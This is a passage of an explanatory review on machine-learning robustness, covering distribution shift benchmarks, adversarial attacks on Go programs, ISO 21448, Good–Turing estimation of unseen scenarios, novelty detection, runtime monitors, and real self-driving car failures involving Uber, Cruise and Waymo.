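Simulated weather also has limits. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but a program that adds fog to an ordinary photograph has no distance data. This difference could matter a great deal for a runway several kilometres away.

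### Rebuilding the test sets

In another experiment, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*) built new test sets of unaltered images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same sources and, for ImageNet, from a similar period, and gave the people who checked the labels the same instructions. The new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000 images and the new ImageNet set had 10,000.

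Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet network's accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

One suspicion was that researchers had tuned their networks to the old test images for years. In that case, the newest networks should have gained little on the new images. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the old ImageNet set brought about 1.1 points on the new one:

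new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the networks regained almost exactly their original accuracy.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later explained much of the drop. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the difficulty of the two sets by using the share of people who agreed that an image fitted its label. With only a few people per image, this share is partly luck, so an image chosen for a high share will tend to get a lower one when more people judge it. After Engstrom and colleagues measured the shares again and corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

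The correction makes the experiment much weaker evidence of fragility. But Taori and colleagues cite a study in which people were about equally accurate on both ImageNet sets, so whatever made the new images harder seems to have affected networks more than people.

### Recent image models

Networks have become much better at these tests since 2019. *DINOv3* is an image model from Meta, trained on about 1.7 billion images (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025). With a simple classifier on top, its accuracy was about 88% on ImageNet and about 81% on the rebuilt set, where the 2019 formula would predict roughly 78%. Its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C was about 20%, compared with 76.7% for ResNet-50.

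This agrees with Taori and colleagues, who reported that training on much larger and more varied data was the only remedy they found that helped across several natural shifts. The benefit was small and uneven at the time. One network trained on 300 million images did no better on the rebuilt ImageNet set than expected from its ordinary accuracy.

DINOv3's training collection of more than a billion images probably includes many that are foggy, blurred or badly compressed, so conditions that were abnormal for a 2019 network may be ordinary for DINOv3. This benefits its users, but it makes the old tests less informative about conditions still missing from the training data, such as an unusual camera fault.

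### Go programs that lose to strange play

A Go program can be highly skilled on average and still fail on rare inputs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a program much stronger than any human player. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

The opponent won by exploiting KataGo's mistakes rather than by playing Go well. In its most effective strategy, it lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the opponent's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a large part of the board. Human experts learned the strategy and beat strong programs without a computer's help. The strategy also worked against other Go programs that the opponent had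 never played during its training.

Every move was legal, so these positions lie inside the program's operating domain. They are not small perturbations of ordinary positions. Strong players have no reason to create them, and KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, so its training games presumably contained very few of them.

The strategy was an unknown input until someone discovered it, and from then on developers could train against it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), tested three defences:

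- training on hand-made positions that contain the ring;
- repeated rounds in which the attacker and the defender each learned to beat the other;
- replacing KataGo's usual type of network with a transformer.

Some of the defended programs could beat the old attackers, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the ring strategy.

A system that passes a test for a named condition may therefore handle only the examples in that test. The developers knew about the ring and had as many examples as they wanted, in a game with exact rules and no sensor noise. A car's developers have none of these advantages when they add the lorry with traffic lights to their training data. But a lorry doesn't adapt to defeat the car, so the failure rate in traffic should be far lower than 97%.

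### Does local robustness predict global robustness?

Developers can test local robustness cheaply because they need only the existing images. If networks that resist small perturbations also performed better in fog or at new airports, developers could skip much of the expensive data collection.

To find out, researchers have to allow for ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate under the shift, but it loses far more. They define a model's effective robustness as

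ρ = (accuracy under the shift) − β(ordinary accuracy),

where β is the shifted accuracy that one would expect from ordinary models with the same ordinary accuracy. If ordinary models with 80% and 90% typically fell to 70% and 80%, the first model would have ρ = +5 points and the second ρ = −4.

A method with a positive ρ may still not be useful, because it may lower both standard and shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness, τ, the change in shifted accuracy from applying the method to a given model.

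#### Evidence against a link

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. On the rebuilt ImageNet set, effective robustness had almost no correlation with robustness to attacks (−0.05) and only a weak correlation with robustness to artificial corruptions (0.24).

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained more than 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of data sets. Each pair consisted of ordinary test data and "shifted" data, which came from a different source but had the same categories. The best network design misclassified an average of 10.1% of the ordinary images and 36.4% of the shifted ones. Networks that withstood attacks tended to do better on the shifted data, but their higher accuracy on ordinary data explained this almost entirely.

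In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied 706 models, most of them trained to resist attacks. They found no evident correlation between accuracy under attack and accuracy on shifted images for CIFAR-10, and a weak one for ImageNet. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results. The shifted images include artificially corrupted images and images from other collections. The attacks change each colour value by up to 8/255.

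| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck, designed to withstand corruption | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% |
| PLAT, designed to withstand corruption | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% |
| BDM, a leading attack-resistant network | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% |
| Small network with PGD adversarial training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% |

CARD-Deck and PLAT were leading methods on a public ranking for corrupted images, yet they have almost no resistance to attacks, so a developer can achieve one kind of robustness with practically none of the other. The two attack-resistant networks lose more accuracy on shifted images, 17 to 19 points compared with 13 to 14. The networks differ in size and training, so this doesn't prove that resistance to attacks caused the larger loss.

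#### Evidence for a link

The strongest evidence of transfer comes from small natural changes. Taori and colleagues tested models on neighbouring video frames that look alike to people, and scored each model on its worst answer within each group of frames. Attack-resistant models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another.

However, the relative robustness of ResNet-50 networks trained to resist attacks was negative. On average, they were 8.5 points less accurate on the first set of neighbouring frames than the same network with ordinary training, and 0.7 points less accurate on the second. Their accuracy fell less between frames but started lower, so the ordinary network still gave more correct answers.

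Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar effect with short sequences of slightly changing images, on which ordinary networks were surprisingly unstable. As an object gradually changed size, ResNet-18 gave different answers for neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. On a smaller version of the test, a defence called Adversarial Logit Pairing reduced the rate of these switches by 41% across many kinds of small disturbance. Other researchers had already broken this defence with stronger attacks, so a method can fail to resist attacks and still make a network steadier under ordinary noise and blur.

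In one clear case, the benefit of adversarial training also transferred to a large natural shift. Taori and colleagues report that, on a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, one network with adversarial training had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7, so it was better in absolute terms too. This may be because the training made it rely less on fine texture, which a painting doesn't reproduce. Similarly, Hendrycks and Dietterich report that training ResNet-50 on repainted photographs as well as normal ones, to weaken its reliance on texture, reduced its mCE from 76.7% to 69.3%.

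Some studies that seem to support a link instead test whether resistance to attacks persists when the images change. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained networks on several kinds of images and found that both measured and certified robustness carried over to a kind the networks had not seen. Li and colleagues trained networks on a single source and found that accuracy under attack fell by 18 to 27 points on average when the images came from a shifted source. On ImageNet, raising accuracy under attack by ten points on clear images raised it by only about one point in simulated fog.

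The evidence on language models is thin. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) compared the two kinds of robustness in three models that are now old. The relationship was roughly neutral for the smaller LLaMA2 model, negative for the larger one and positive for Mixtral. The paper suggests that model size and design explain these differences, but describes this explanation as not definite.

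#### Why the results differ

Differences in the size and kind of the changes explain much of the disagreement. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains that increasing the straight-line distance to the nearest adversarial example provably makes a network more robust to random noise. Random noise is the same kind of change as an adversarial one, and neighbouring video frames are also close to each other, at least to a viewer.

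The usual attack on CIFAR-10 may change a colour value by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range, while thick fog can change most of the image by many times that amount. A picture of a new airport is not an altered version of a known image, so the distance between the two means very little. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* likewise argues that, for many natural shifts, the distances used to compute attacks do not match the changes that occur in practice.

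Adversarial training also tends to reduce ordinary accuracy, which best predicted accuracy on shifted data in Wenzel and colleagues' experiments. The training can therefore make a network more stable but less accurate in new conditions, as happened with the video frames.

The results also depend on which networks are tested. Wenzel and colleagues found that errors under attack and errors on artificially corrupted images were highly correlated, which seems to contradict the results for CARD-Deck and PLAT. But they tested general-purpose networks with no special training against attacks, which may improve on both tests simply by becoming more accurate. CARD-Deck's developers worked specifically on corruption, and we can infer little from the correlation about a network optimised for only one of the two tests.

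On this evidence, local robustness is a reasonable predictor of how a network will handle slight sensor noise, but a poor predictor of how it will handle new places, times or cameras.

#### Better predictors

Ordinary accuracy is a better guide. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that it predicts accuracy well under many distribution shifts but poorly under random noise on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues found that the relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under noise was much stronger among adversarially trained networks, probably because noise hurts those networks less and more evenly.

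Wenzel and colleagues found a clear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy for only some of their pairs of data sets. In other pairs, networks with almost identical ordinary accuracy had very different accuracy on the shifted data, or all the networks did badly on it. They never found higher ordinary accuracy systematically going with lower shifted accuracy, but *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases where it does.

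In experiments by Wenzel and colleagues, the best predictor of a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data was its accuracy on other real data from outside the training set, and artificially corrupted data was not an adequate substitute. Developers who want to know how a runway detector will perform at an unfamiliar airport should therefore keep the images from several airports out of the training data and test on those.

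## Unknown inputs

Holding back several airports from the training data shows how well a runway detector works at unfamiliar airports, but only at those whose images somebody collected. Every test set is limited to conditions that somebody thought of or happened to record, and collecting more images of those conditions does not remove the limit. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023), a survey of methods for producing test situations, points out that some traffic situations are impossible to anticipate, so no database contains them until they happen.

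For this reason, *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) considers it generally impractical to measure the overall robustness of an AI system. It advises engineers to break robustness down into resistance to specific, well-defined conditions, such as fog and heavy rain for a driverless train. This approach works for abnormal inputs, but unknown inputs need other methods.

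### Four kinds of driving scenario

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is a car-industry standard that explicitly deals with unknown situations. An older series, ISO 26262, covers faults in a car's electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers cars that behave dangerously even though nothing is broken, because their specification has a gap or their sensors and software are not good enough for the situation. According to its introduction, this is particularly relevant to machine learning.

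The standard divides scenarios by whether people know about them and whether they make the car behave dangerously. Here are the four combinations, with invented examples:

| | The car behaves safely | The car behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A traffic light at a junction, which the car obeys | Low sun that hides a red light from the camera (Area 2) |
| **Unknown** | A lorry carrying traffic lights, which the car ignores | The same lorry, when the car brakes for its lights (Area 3) |

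Developers try to shrink both Area 2 and Area 3. They look for unknown scenarios by driving on real roads, or by varying the details of known scenarios systematically or at random. If they find the lorry scenario, it moves from Area 3 to Area 2. They can then change the software, restrict where the car may drive itself, or make it hand control back to the driver. The scenario leaves Area 2 once the car handles the lorry safely.

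Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) emphasise in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the size of an area is the number of scenarios in it, not the amount of risk. Risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how much harm it does. Fixing 900 scenarios that each occur once in a billion kilometres prevents fewer dangerous events than fixing one that occurs once in a million kilometres.

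Nobody can list what remains in Area 3, so the standard requires statistical evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose developers accept one dangerous event per million kilometres. By the rule of three, about three million kilometres without such an event would show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. The great advantage of this method is that testers don't need to know what might go wrong. But the test driving has to be representative of customers' driving, and strictly speaking the result applies only to the software version tested.

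*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) observes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining how many dangerous scenarios there are or how often they occur. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) makes the more basic objection that the standard presumes developers can write a sufficiently complete specification before they sell the car. But the standard also requires manufacturers to set up a process for monitoring cars in service, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) says this process can be used to check the original risk estimate. Monitoring can correct a wrong estimate, but only after the cars have exposed people to the risk.

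### Estimating the chance of something new

Developers can estimate how likely they are to meet a situation that nobody has seen, even though they cannot describe it. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's codebreaking work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a test car records 10,000 traffic situations, and people sort them into kinds. Some kinds occur hundreds of times, while 50 kinds occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next situation will be of a new kind is

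f₁/n = 50/10,000 = 0.5%,

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of observations.

This works because exactly 50 of the 10,000 observations are the only ones of their kind. If we shuffle the observations, the last one has a 0.5% chance of being one of those 50, and so of being a kind that doesn't appear among the other 9,999. The next observation should have almost the same chance of being a new kind.

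The algebra gives the same result. A kind with probability p is missing from n observations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. On average, the total probability of all the missing kinds is

Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ,

while the average of f₁/n is

Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

The two differ only by a factor of 1 − p in each term, which is close to 1 for rare kinds. The estimate is therefore too high on average, but by less than 1/n.

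An individual estimate can be further off. If another 40 kinds occurred exactly twice, its standard error would be about √(50 + 2 × 40)/10,000, or 0.11 percentage points. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the mean squared error for the least favourable mix of kinds at about 0.6/n with n observations. For 10,000 observations, the typical error would then be roughly 0.8 percentage points.

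Software testers use the same estimate when they feed a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) treats each new behaviour of the program as a newly discovered species, and takes the inverse of the estimate as the expected number of inputs until the next discovery. If the estimate is 0.5%, the expected number is 200.

A related calculation gives the chance that a data set contains no examples of a particular kind of situation. If that kind makes up 0.1% of driving, the chance that it is absent from 10,000 observations is only about 0.005%. If it makes up 0.001%, the chance is about 90%. A thousand kinds this rare would together make up 1% of all driving, and the test car would probably miss about 905 of them.

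### What the estimate assumes

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that observations are independent, but consecutive video frames are strongly dependent. If the 10,000 observations are consecutive frames, almost every situation fills many of them, so hardly any kind appears only once. The estimate then falls towards zero even if the car has driven down only one street.

Estimating from past recordings also assumes that the world won't change. If a city introduces electric scooters next year, last year's recordings can't be used to estimate how often cars will encounter them.

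Perhaps the most awkward assumption is that people agree on what counts as a kind. If every traffic situation counts as "driving", the next one is never new. If each camera image is its own kind, practically every image appears only once, and the estimated chance that the next one is new is close to 100%.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show how much the definition of a kind of situation matters. They studied motion sensors worn during activities such as walking and climbing stairs, and measured the share of situations whose kind had fewer than a required number of examples. Sorting 1,533 short recordings by activity gave 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and then adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share with too few examples grew, although the recordings were the same.

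With still finer definitions, Pal and colleagues found that about 95% of another set of sensor recordings belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. The figure was nearly the same for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and they concluded that poor coverage is a general property of machine learning in use. This is weak evidence for that. There are so many diagnosis codes that most will inevitably appear fewer than five times among 275 admissions, and coarser codes would have given a lower figure. The 1,533 sensor recordings came from only two people and were not independent. Each five-second recording started 2.5 seconds after the previous one, so neighbouring recordings shared half their data.

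Even a perfect estimate would not measure harm. The 0.5% may consist entirely of oddly painted vans that the car handles without trouble, or it may include a kind of obstacle that the car drives into. If people can judge which kinds are dangerous, they can count only those, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) does for any chosen set of "interesting" items. If two of the 50 singletons are dangerous, the estimated chance of meeting a new dangerous kind next is 0.02%. An estimate based on two cases is very rough, and if no singletons were dangerous, the estimate would be zero, which would not prove that the car is safe.

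*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that if no error has appeared so far, the Good–Turing estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one, because an error would be a new kind of behaviour. In the example, this limit is 0.5%, but if the testers can recognise every failure, the rule of three gives a limit of 0.03% from the same 10,000 observations. Good–Turing is more useful for deciding whether to collect more data, since it measures how quickly new kinds of behaviour are appearing.

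### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Neither estimate indicates whether the scene in front of a car is new. Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag inputs that do not resemble the training data. Such a detector, here called a novelty detector to distinguish it from the runway detector, gives higher scores to more familiar images. The system accepts images that score above a threshold and refuses the rest.

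The simplest score is the network's highest confidence in any label. Other scores measure how far the network's internal activations on an image are from its activations on the training images. If the network was trained on images and text together, the novelty detector can compare the image with the names of the known categories and with a long list of other words, and give it a low score if the other words fit better.

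A novelty detector can wrongly refuse a familiar image or wrongly accept an unfamiliar one. Raising the threshold makes the first mistake more common and the second less common. To compare novelty detectors, researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then report the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. They call this share FPR@95, and lower is better. Another measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

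Suppose a car processes 10,000 images, of which 50 are unfamiliar, and its novelty detector has an FPR@95 of 60%. The detector accepts 30 of the unfamiliar images and refuses 20. It also refuses 5% of the 9,950 familiar images, or about 498. Only about one refusal in 26 is justified, so drivers would soon learn to ignore the warning.

An FPR@95 of 60% is realistic. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports these results for a novelty detector that compares images with words:

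| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Unfamiliar images accepted (FPR@95) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO, objects from other categories | 60.90% |
| ImageNet | Textures | 18.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 60.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 37.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | 0.00% |

The same method perfectly distinguishes digits from colour photographs but accepts more than a third of the photographs that show other kinds of object. A developer who tested it only on digits would wrongly believe that it rejects all unknown inputs.

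*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) is probably the hardest recent test. The researchers searched ImageNet's test photographs for images that people had mistakenly put into one of its 1,000 categories, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". They collected 655 such images, and every combination of classifier and novelty detector they tried had an FPR@95 of at least 51%. DINOv3, which did so well on blurred and foggy photographs, accepted 64.4% of the images even with the best of 21 scores. People had already mistaken these images for known categories, so the average unfamiliar object should be easier to detect.

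All these tests use objects from outside the list of categories, but an input can be unknown without containing any such object. For example, lorries and traffic lights are both likely to be common in a car's training data. A novelty detector that looks for unfamiliar objects could reasonably accept an input that contains both, since only the combination is new.

### Likelihood and learnability

Some generative models can compute a likelihood for any image, so a system could refuse images with a low likelihood. This approach seems more principled, but it can fail. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs themselves. A system that used this likelihood as its score would accept the house numbers more readily than the photographs.

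This can happen even when a model has learned its training data perfectly. Suppose an "image" consists of 3,072 numbers, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The all-zero image has the highest probability density, e¹⁵³⁶ times that of a typical sample. Yet samples almost never look like it, because their distance from it is nearly always close to √3,072, or about 55. Anyone who saw the all-zero image would recognize that it was not an ordinary sample. Similarly, a model can assign a high likelihood to smooth, simple pictures after training on more varied ones.

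Any method is also limited in what it can learn from familiar data alone. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. If unfamiliar inputs lie between 2 and 3, a threshold of 1.5 separates them perfectly. If they lie between 0.5 and 1, no rule can separate them, because 0.7 could belong to either group. The training data are identical in both cases, so the developer cannot use them to tell which case applies. Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that detection is not learnable when the possible unfamiliar data are unrestricted, or when they overlap with the familiar data. They also found conditions under which it is learnable, but these restrict what the unfamiliar data can be, which developers don't know when inputs are unknown.

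### Testing with chosen unknowns

To measure how well a novelty detector works, researchers have to choose examples of unfamiliar data. The test therefore covers only unknowns they anticipated, while the detector is also meant to catch ones they didn't. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) calls reliable evaluation an open problem because infinitely many situations could count as unknown.

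The choice of test set has misled researchers. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) examined at least seven novelty detectors that were almost perfect at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from a standard set of house-number images. Their robustness differed when the test included variations outside that set. *In or Out?* (2023) reports that most of the "unknown" sets used with ImageNet included objects from ImageNet's own categories, so the tests penalized detectors for correctly accepting familiar objects.

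One remedy is to use three data sets instead of two. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) set the threshold with one kind of unfamiliar data and measured accuracy on another. For example, a tester might set a digit-recognition system's threshold with pictures of clothing, then test the system on pictures of letters. After more than 10,000 experiments, they concluded that tests with only two data sets give overly optimistic results, and that the methods of the time performed close to random guessing on larger, more realistic images. Today's methods are considerably better, but the procedure still makes sense because a company will always have to set its threshold before it knows what its cars will encounter.

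Another remedy is to generate the unfamiliar images by computer. *Raising the Bar* does this to avoid relying on arbitrarily chosen data sets, and the generated images were harder for the best novelty detectors to detect. However, someone still has to define what counts as unfamiliar before a program can generate it.

Rozumnyi and colleagues relied less on imagination, because they used strange images that had entered ImageNet by accident. But they started with 2,597 doubtful photographs and kept only those that annotators could confidently assign to a category outside ImageNet. They excluded 980 because the annotators could not settle on a label. Some of these were merely blurred or damaged, but the rule also excludes anything that nobody could name.

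Together, these remedies make the circularity less damaging, but they do not remove it. A novelty detector that succeeds on many kinds of data its developers never used is more trustworthy than one that succeeds on a single familiar benchmark. Failures are more conclusive than successes, because a detector that accepts half of the misfiled ImageNet photographs cannot be relied on to flag everything new.

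### Monitors and fallbacks

If a component will sometimes fail on inputs that nobody foresaw, engineers can design the rest of the system to survive the failure. Delseny and colleagues describe four zones of operation:

| Zone | Machine-learning component | Whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal work | Works under the intended conditions | Works |
| Robustness | Still works outside those conditions | Works |
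| Resilience | Fails | Other mechanisms prevent a failure |
| Failure | Fails | Fails |

A runway detector might work in clear weather (nominal) and in moderate fog (robustness). In thick fog it does not detect the runway, but another part of the aircraft detects that its output is unreliable and signals the pilots to break off the landing (resilience). If no part of the aircraft detects the problem, the landing continues based on the wrong output (failure).

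Systems usually handle the resilience zone with a runtime monitor, a program that checks the component while it runs. The monitor can test whether inputs and outputs stay within their permitted ranges, whether recent inputs still resemble the training data, or whether the network's units activate in a combination that never occurred in training. Delseny and colleagues describe one design that pairs the network with a simpler controller, which performs less well but can be verified thoroughly by engineers. When the monitor detects a problem, a switch gives control to the simpler controller.

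ISO's draft standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021) defines a fallback in which the driver or the system either takes over the driving or brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside. A sensor blocked by ice could trigger this fallback.

The benefit depends heavily on the monitor. Suppose again that 50 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and that the network gets 25 of these wrong. A monitor that accepts 60% of unfamiliar inputs would let through about 15 of the 25 errors if its misses were unrelated to the network's errors. But the two are often related. For example, a monitor that relies on the network's confidence will miss the errors that the network makes confidently. The first monitor would also trigger the fallback on about 498 of the 9,950 familiar inputs, and each unnecessary stop on a motorway is dangerous.

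In 2021, Delseny and colleagues warned that monitors for unfamiliar inputs were still a research topic and that their reliability was "not guaranteed". That warning still seems to apply, given the benchmark results of 2026.

Engineers can also run several different networks and compare their answers. With two, a disagreement can trigger the fallback, and with three, the system can use the majority answer. This helps only if the networks make different mistakes. Three networks trained on similar images may all brake for the lights on the lorry. Delseny and colleagues regard it as an open challenge to show that supposedly different networks will not fail together.

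A simple fallback is not always available. Companies tend to use machine learning for tasks that no conventional program does equally well, so the simpler controller usually has to do less. Fallbacks therefore provide safety more readily than global robustness. For example, a car that has stopped at the roadside may be safe, but it no longer performs its intended function.

Some monitors can catch inputs that nobody foresaw if they check a general fact about the world instead of a list of known dangers. For example, a rule that traffic lights do not move along the road could stop a car from braking for traffic lights carried on a lorry, even if the engineer who wrote the rule had never imagined such a lorry. The rule would not help if the lorry were parked at the roadside, because the lights would not be moving.

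## Failures of deployed driving systems

When a self-driving car's software is unsure, the car stops, pulls over or asks a person for help. Each of these responses has gone wrong at least once on public roads. Two US agencies publish detailed records of such failures. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and publishes manufacturers' defect and recall notices. For a self-driving car, a recall is usually a software update.

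### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

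The car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, and the car recorded no sensor faults. Its software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" and used that category to predict the object's path.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
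| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her category, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When her category stayed the same for a moment, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

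Even if the software had correctly classified the pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still infer from a pedestrian's movement that she was crossing, but only if it classified her as a pedestrian continuously.

Both local and global robustness therefore failed. The system kept changing its classification of the woman and her bicycle although they stayed the same, much as networks change their answers between neighbouring video frames in the tests by Taori and colleagues. This was a failure of local robustness only in a loose sense, because nobody measured the distance between the successive inputs, and the car travelled about 70 feet during the 1.1 seconds of switching. Global robustness failed because the system could not do its job when someone crossed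 in a place the design did not provide for.

A stable category alone would not have solved the problem, because the software would still have assigned a "bicycle" the goal of travelling along the next lane. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its category changed, and added crossing the road outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

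Uber's car detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the pedestrian required harder braking than the design allowed. Because of concerns about false alarms, Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such cases and relied on the operator to react. The car gave the operator no alert during that second, and she was looking down towards her phone, which had been streaming a video throughout the trip. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly to avoid interference between the two systems' radars. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

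Uber knew about this kind of input but mishandled it. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and it trained operators for such encounters. Under ISO 21448, the scenario was in Area 2 (known and dangerous), and Uber relied on the operator to deal with it.

### Pulling over after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and put her in the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward", according to a Cruise notice published by NHTSA. Luu's summary of an external report to the boards of Cruise and General Motors gives the distance as 20 feet.

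The car was carrying out a fallback by leaving the traffic lane, which is sensible after many collisions but dangerous when somebody is under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and explained, in a passage NHTSA quoted, that the fault might occur when a car had hit someone low on the ground in front of it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, the company acknowledges that pulling over could increase the risk of injury.

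Of the cases here, this one comes closest to an unknown input. The developers had identified collisions as abnormal events and programmed a response to them. But here one car hit a pedestrian, a second car hit her, and the second car then had to decide whether to move. That combination is more like the lorry with traffic lights, because developers could imagine each part and still easily miss the whole.

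A simple rule, such as never moving after hitting a person until a human has checked the scene, would have helped here even if nobody had foreseen the exact sequence of events. But keeping cars stationary until a human responds also causes problems, which became apparent two years later in the same city.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's self-driving cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, though a car may first ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day. But the requests came in faster than employees could answer them, and some waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo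 eventually suspended its service in the area.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten employees each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. Cars hardly wait when ten requests arrive each minute, but when 30 arrive, the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, a new request has 300 others ahead of it and takes 15 minutes to reach an employee.

A dark traffic light is an abnormal input in the sense used here, because engineers had identified it and written a response. A single car would probably have passed a test at one dark junction, and Waymo noted that its procedure had worked during smaller power cuts. But Waymo had not prepared adequately for hundreds of cars encountering dark lights at once while all depending on the same group of people.

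Observers disagreed about what had failed. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is difficult to resolve if the system treats each car as independent. Both explanations are compatible with Waymo's account, and if either is right, tests of a single car's robustness would have missed the problem.

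### Stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove past them while the signals were still active.

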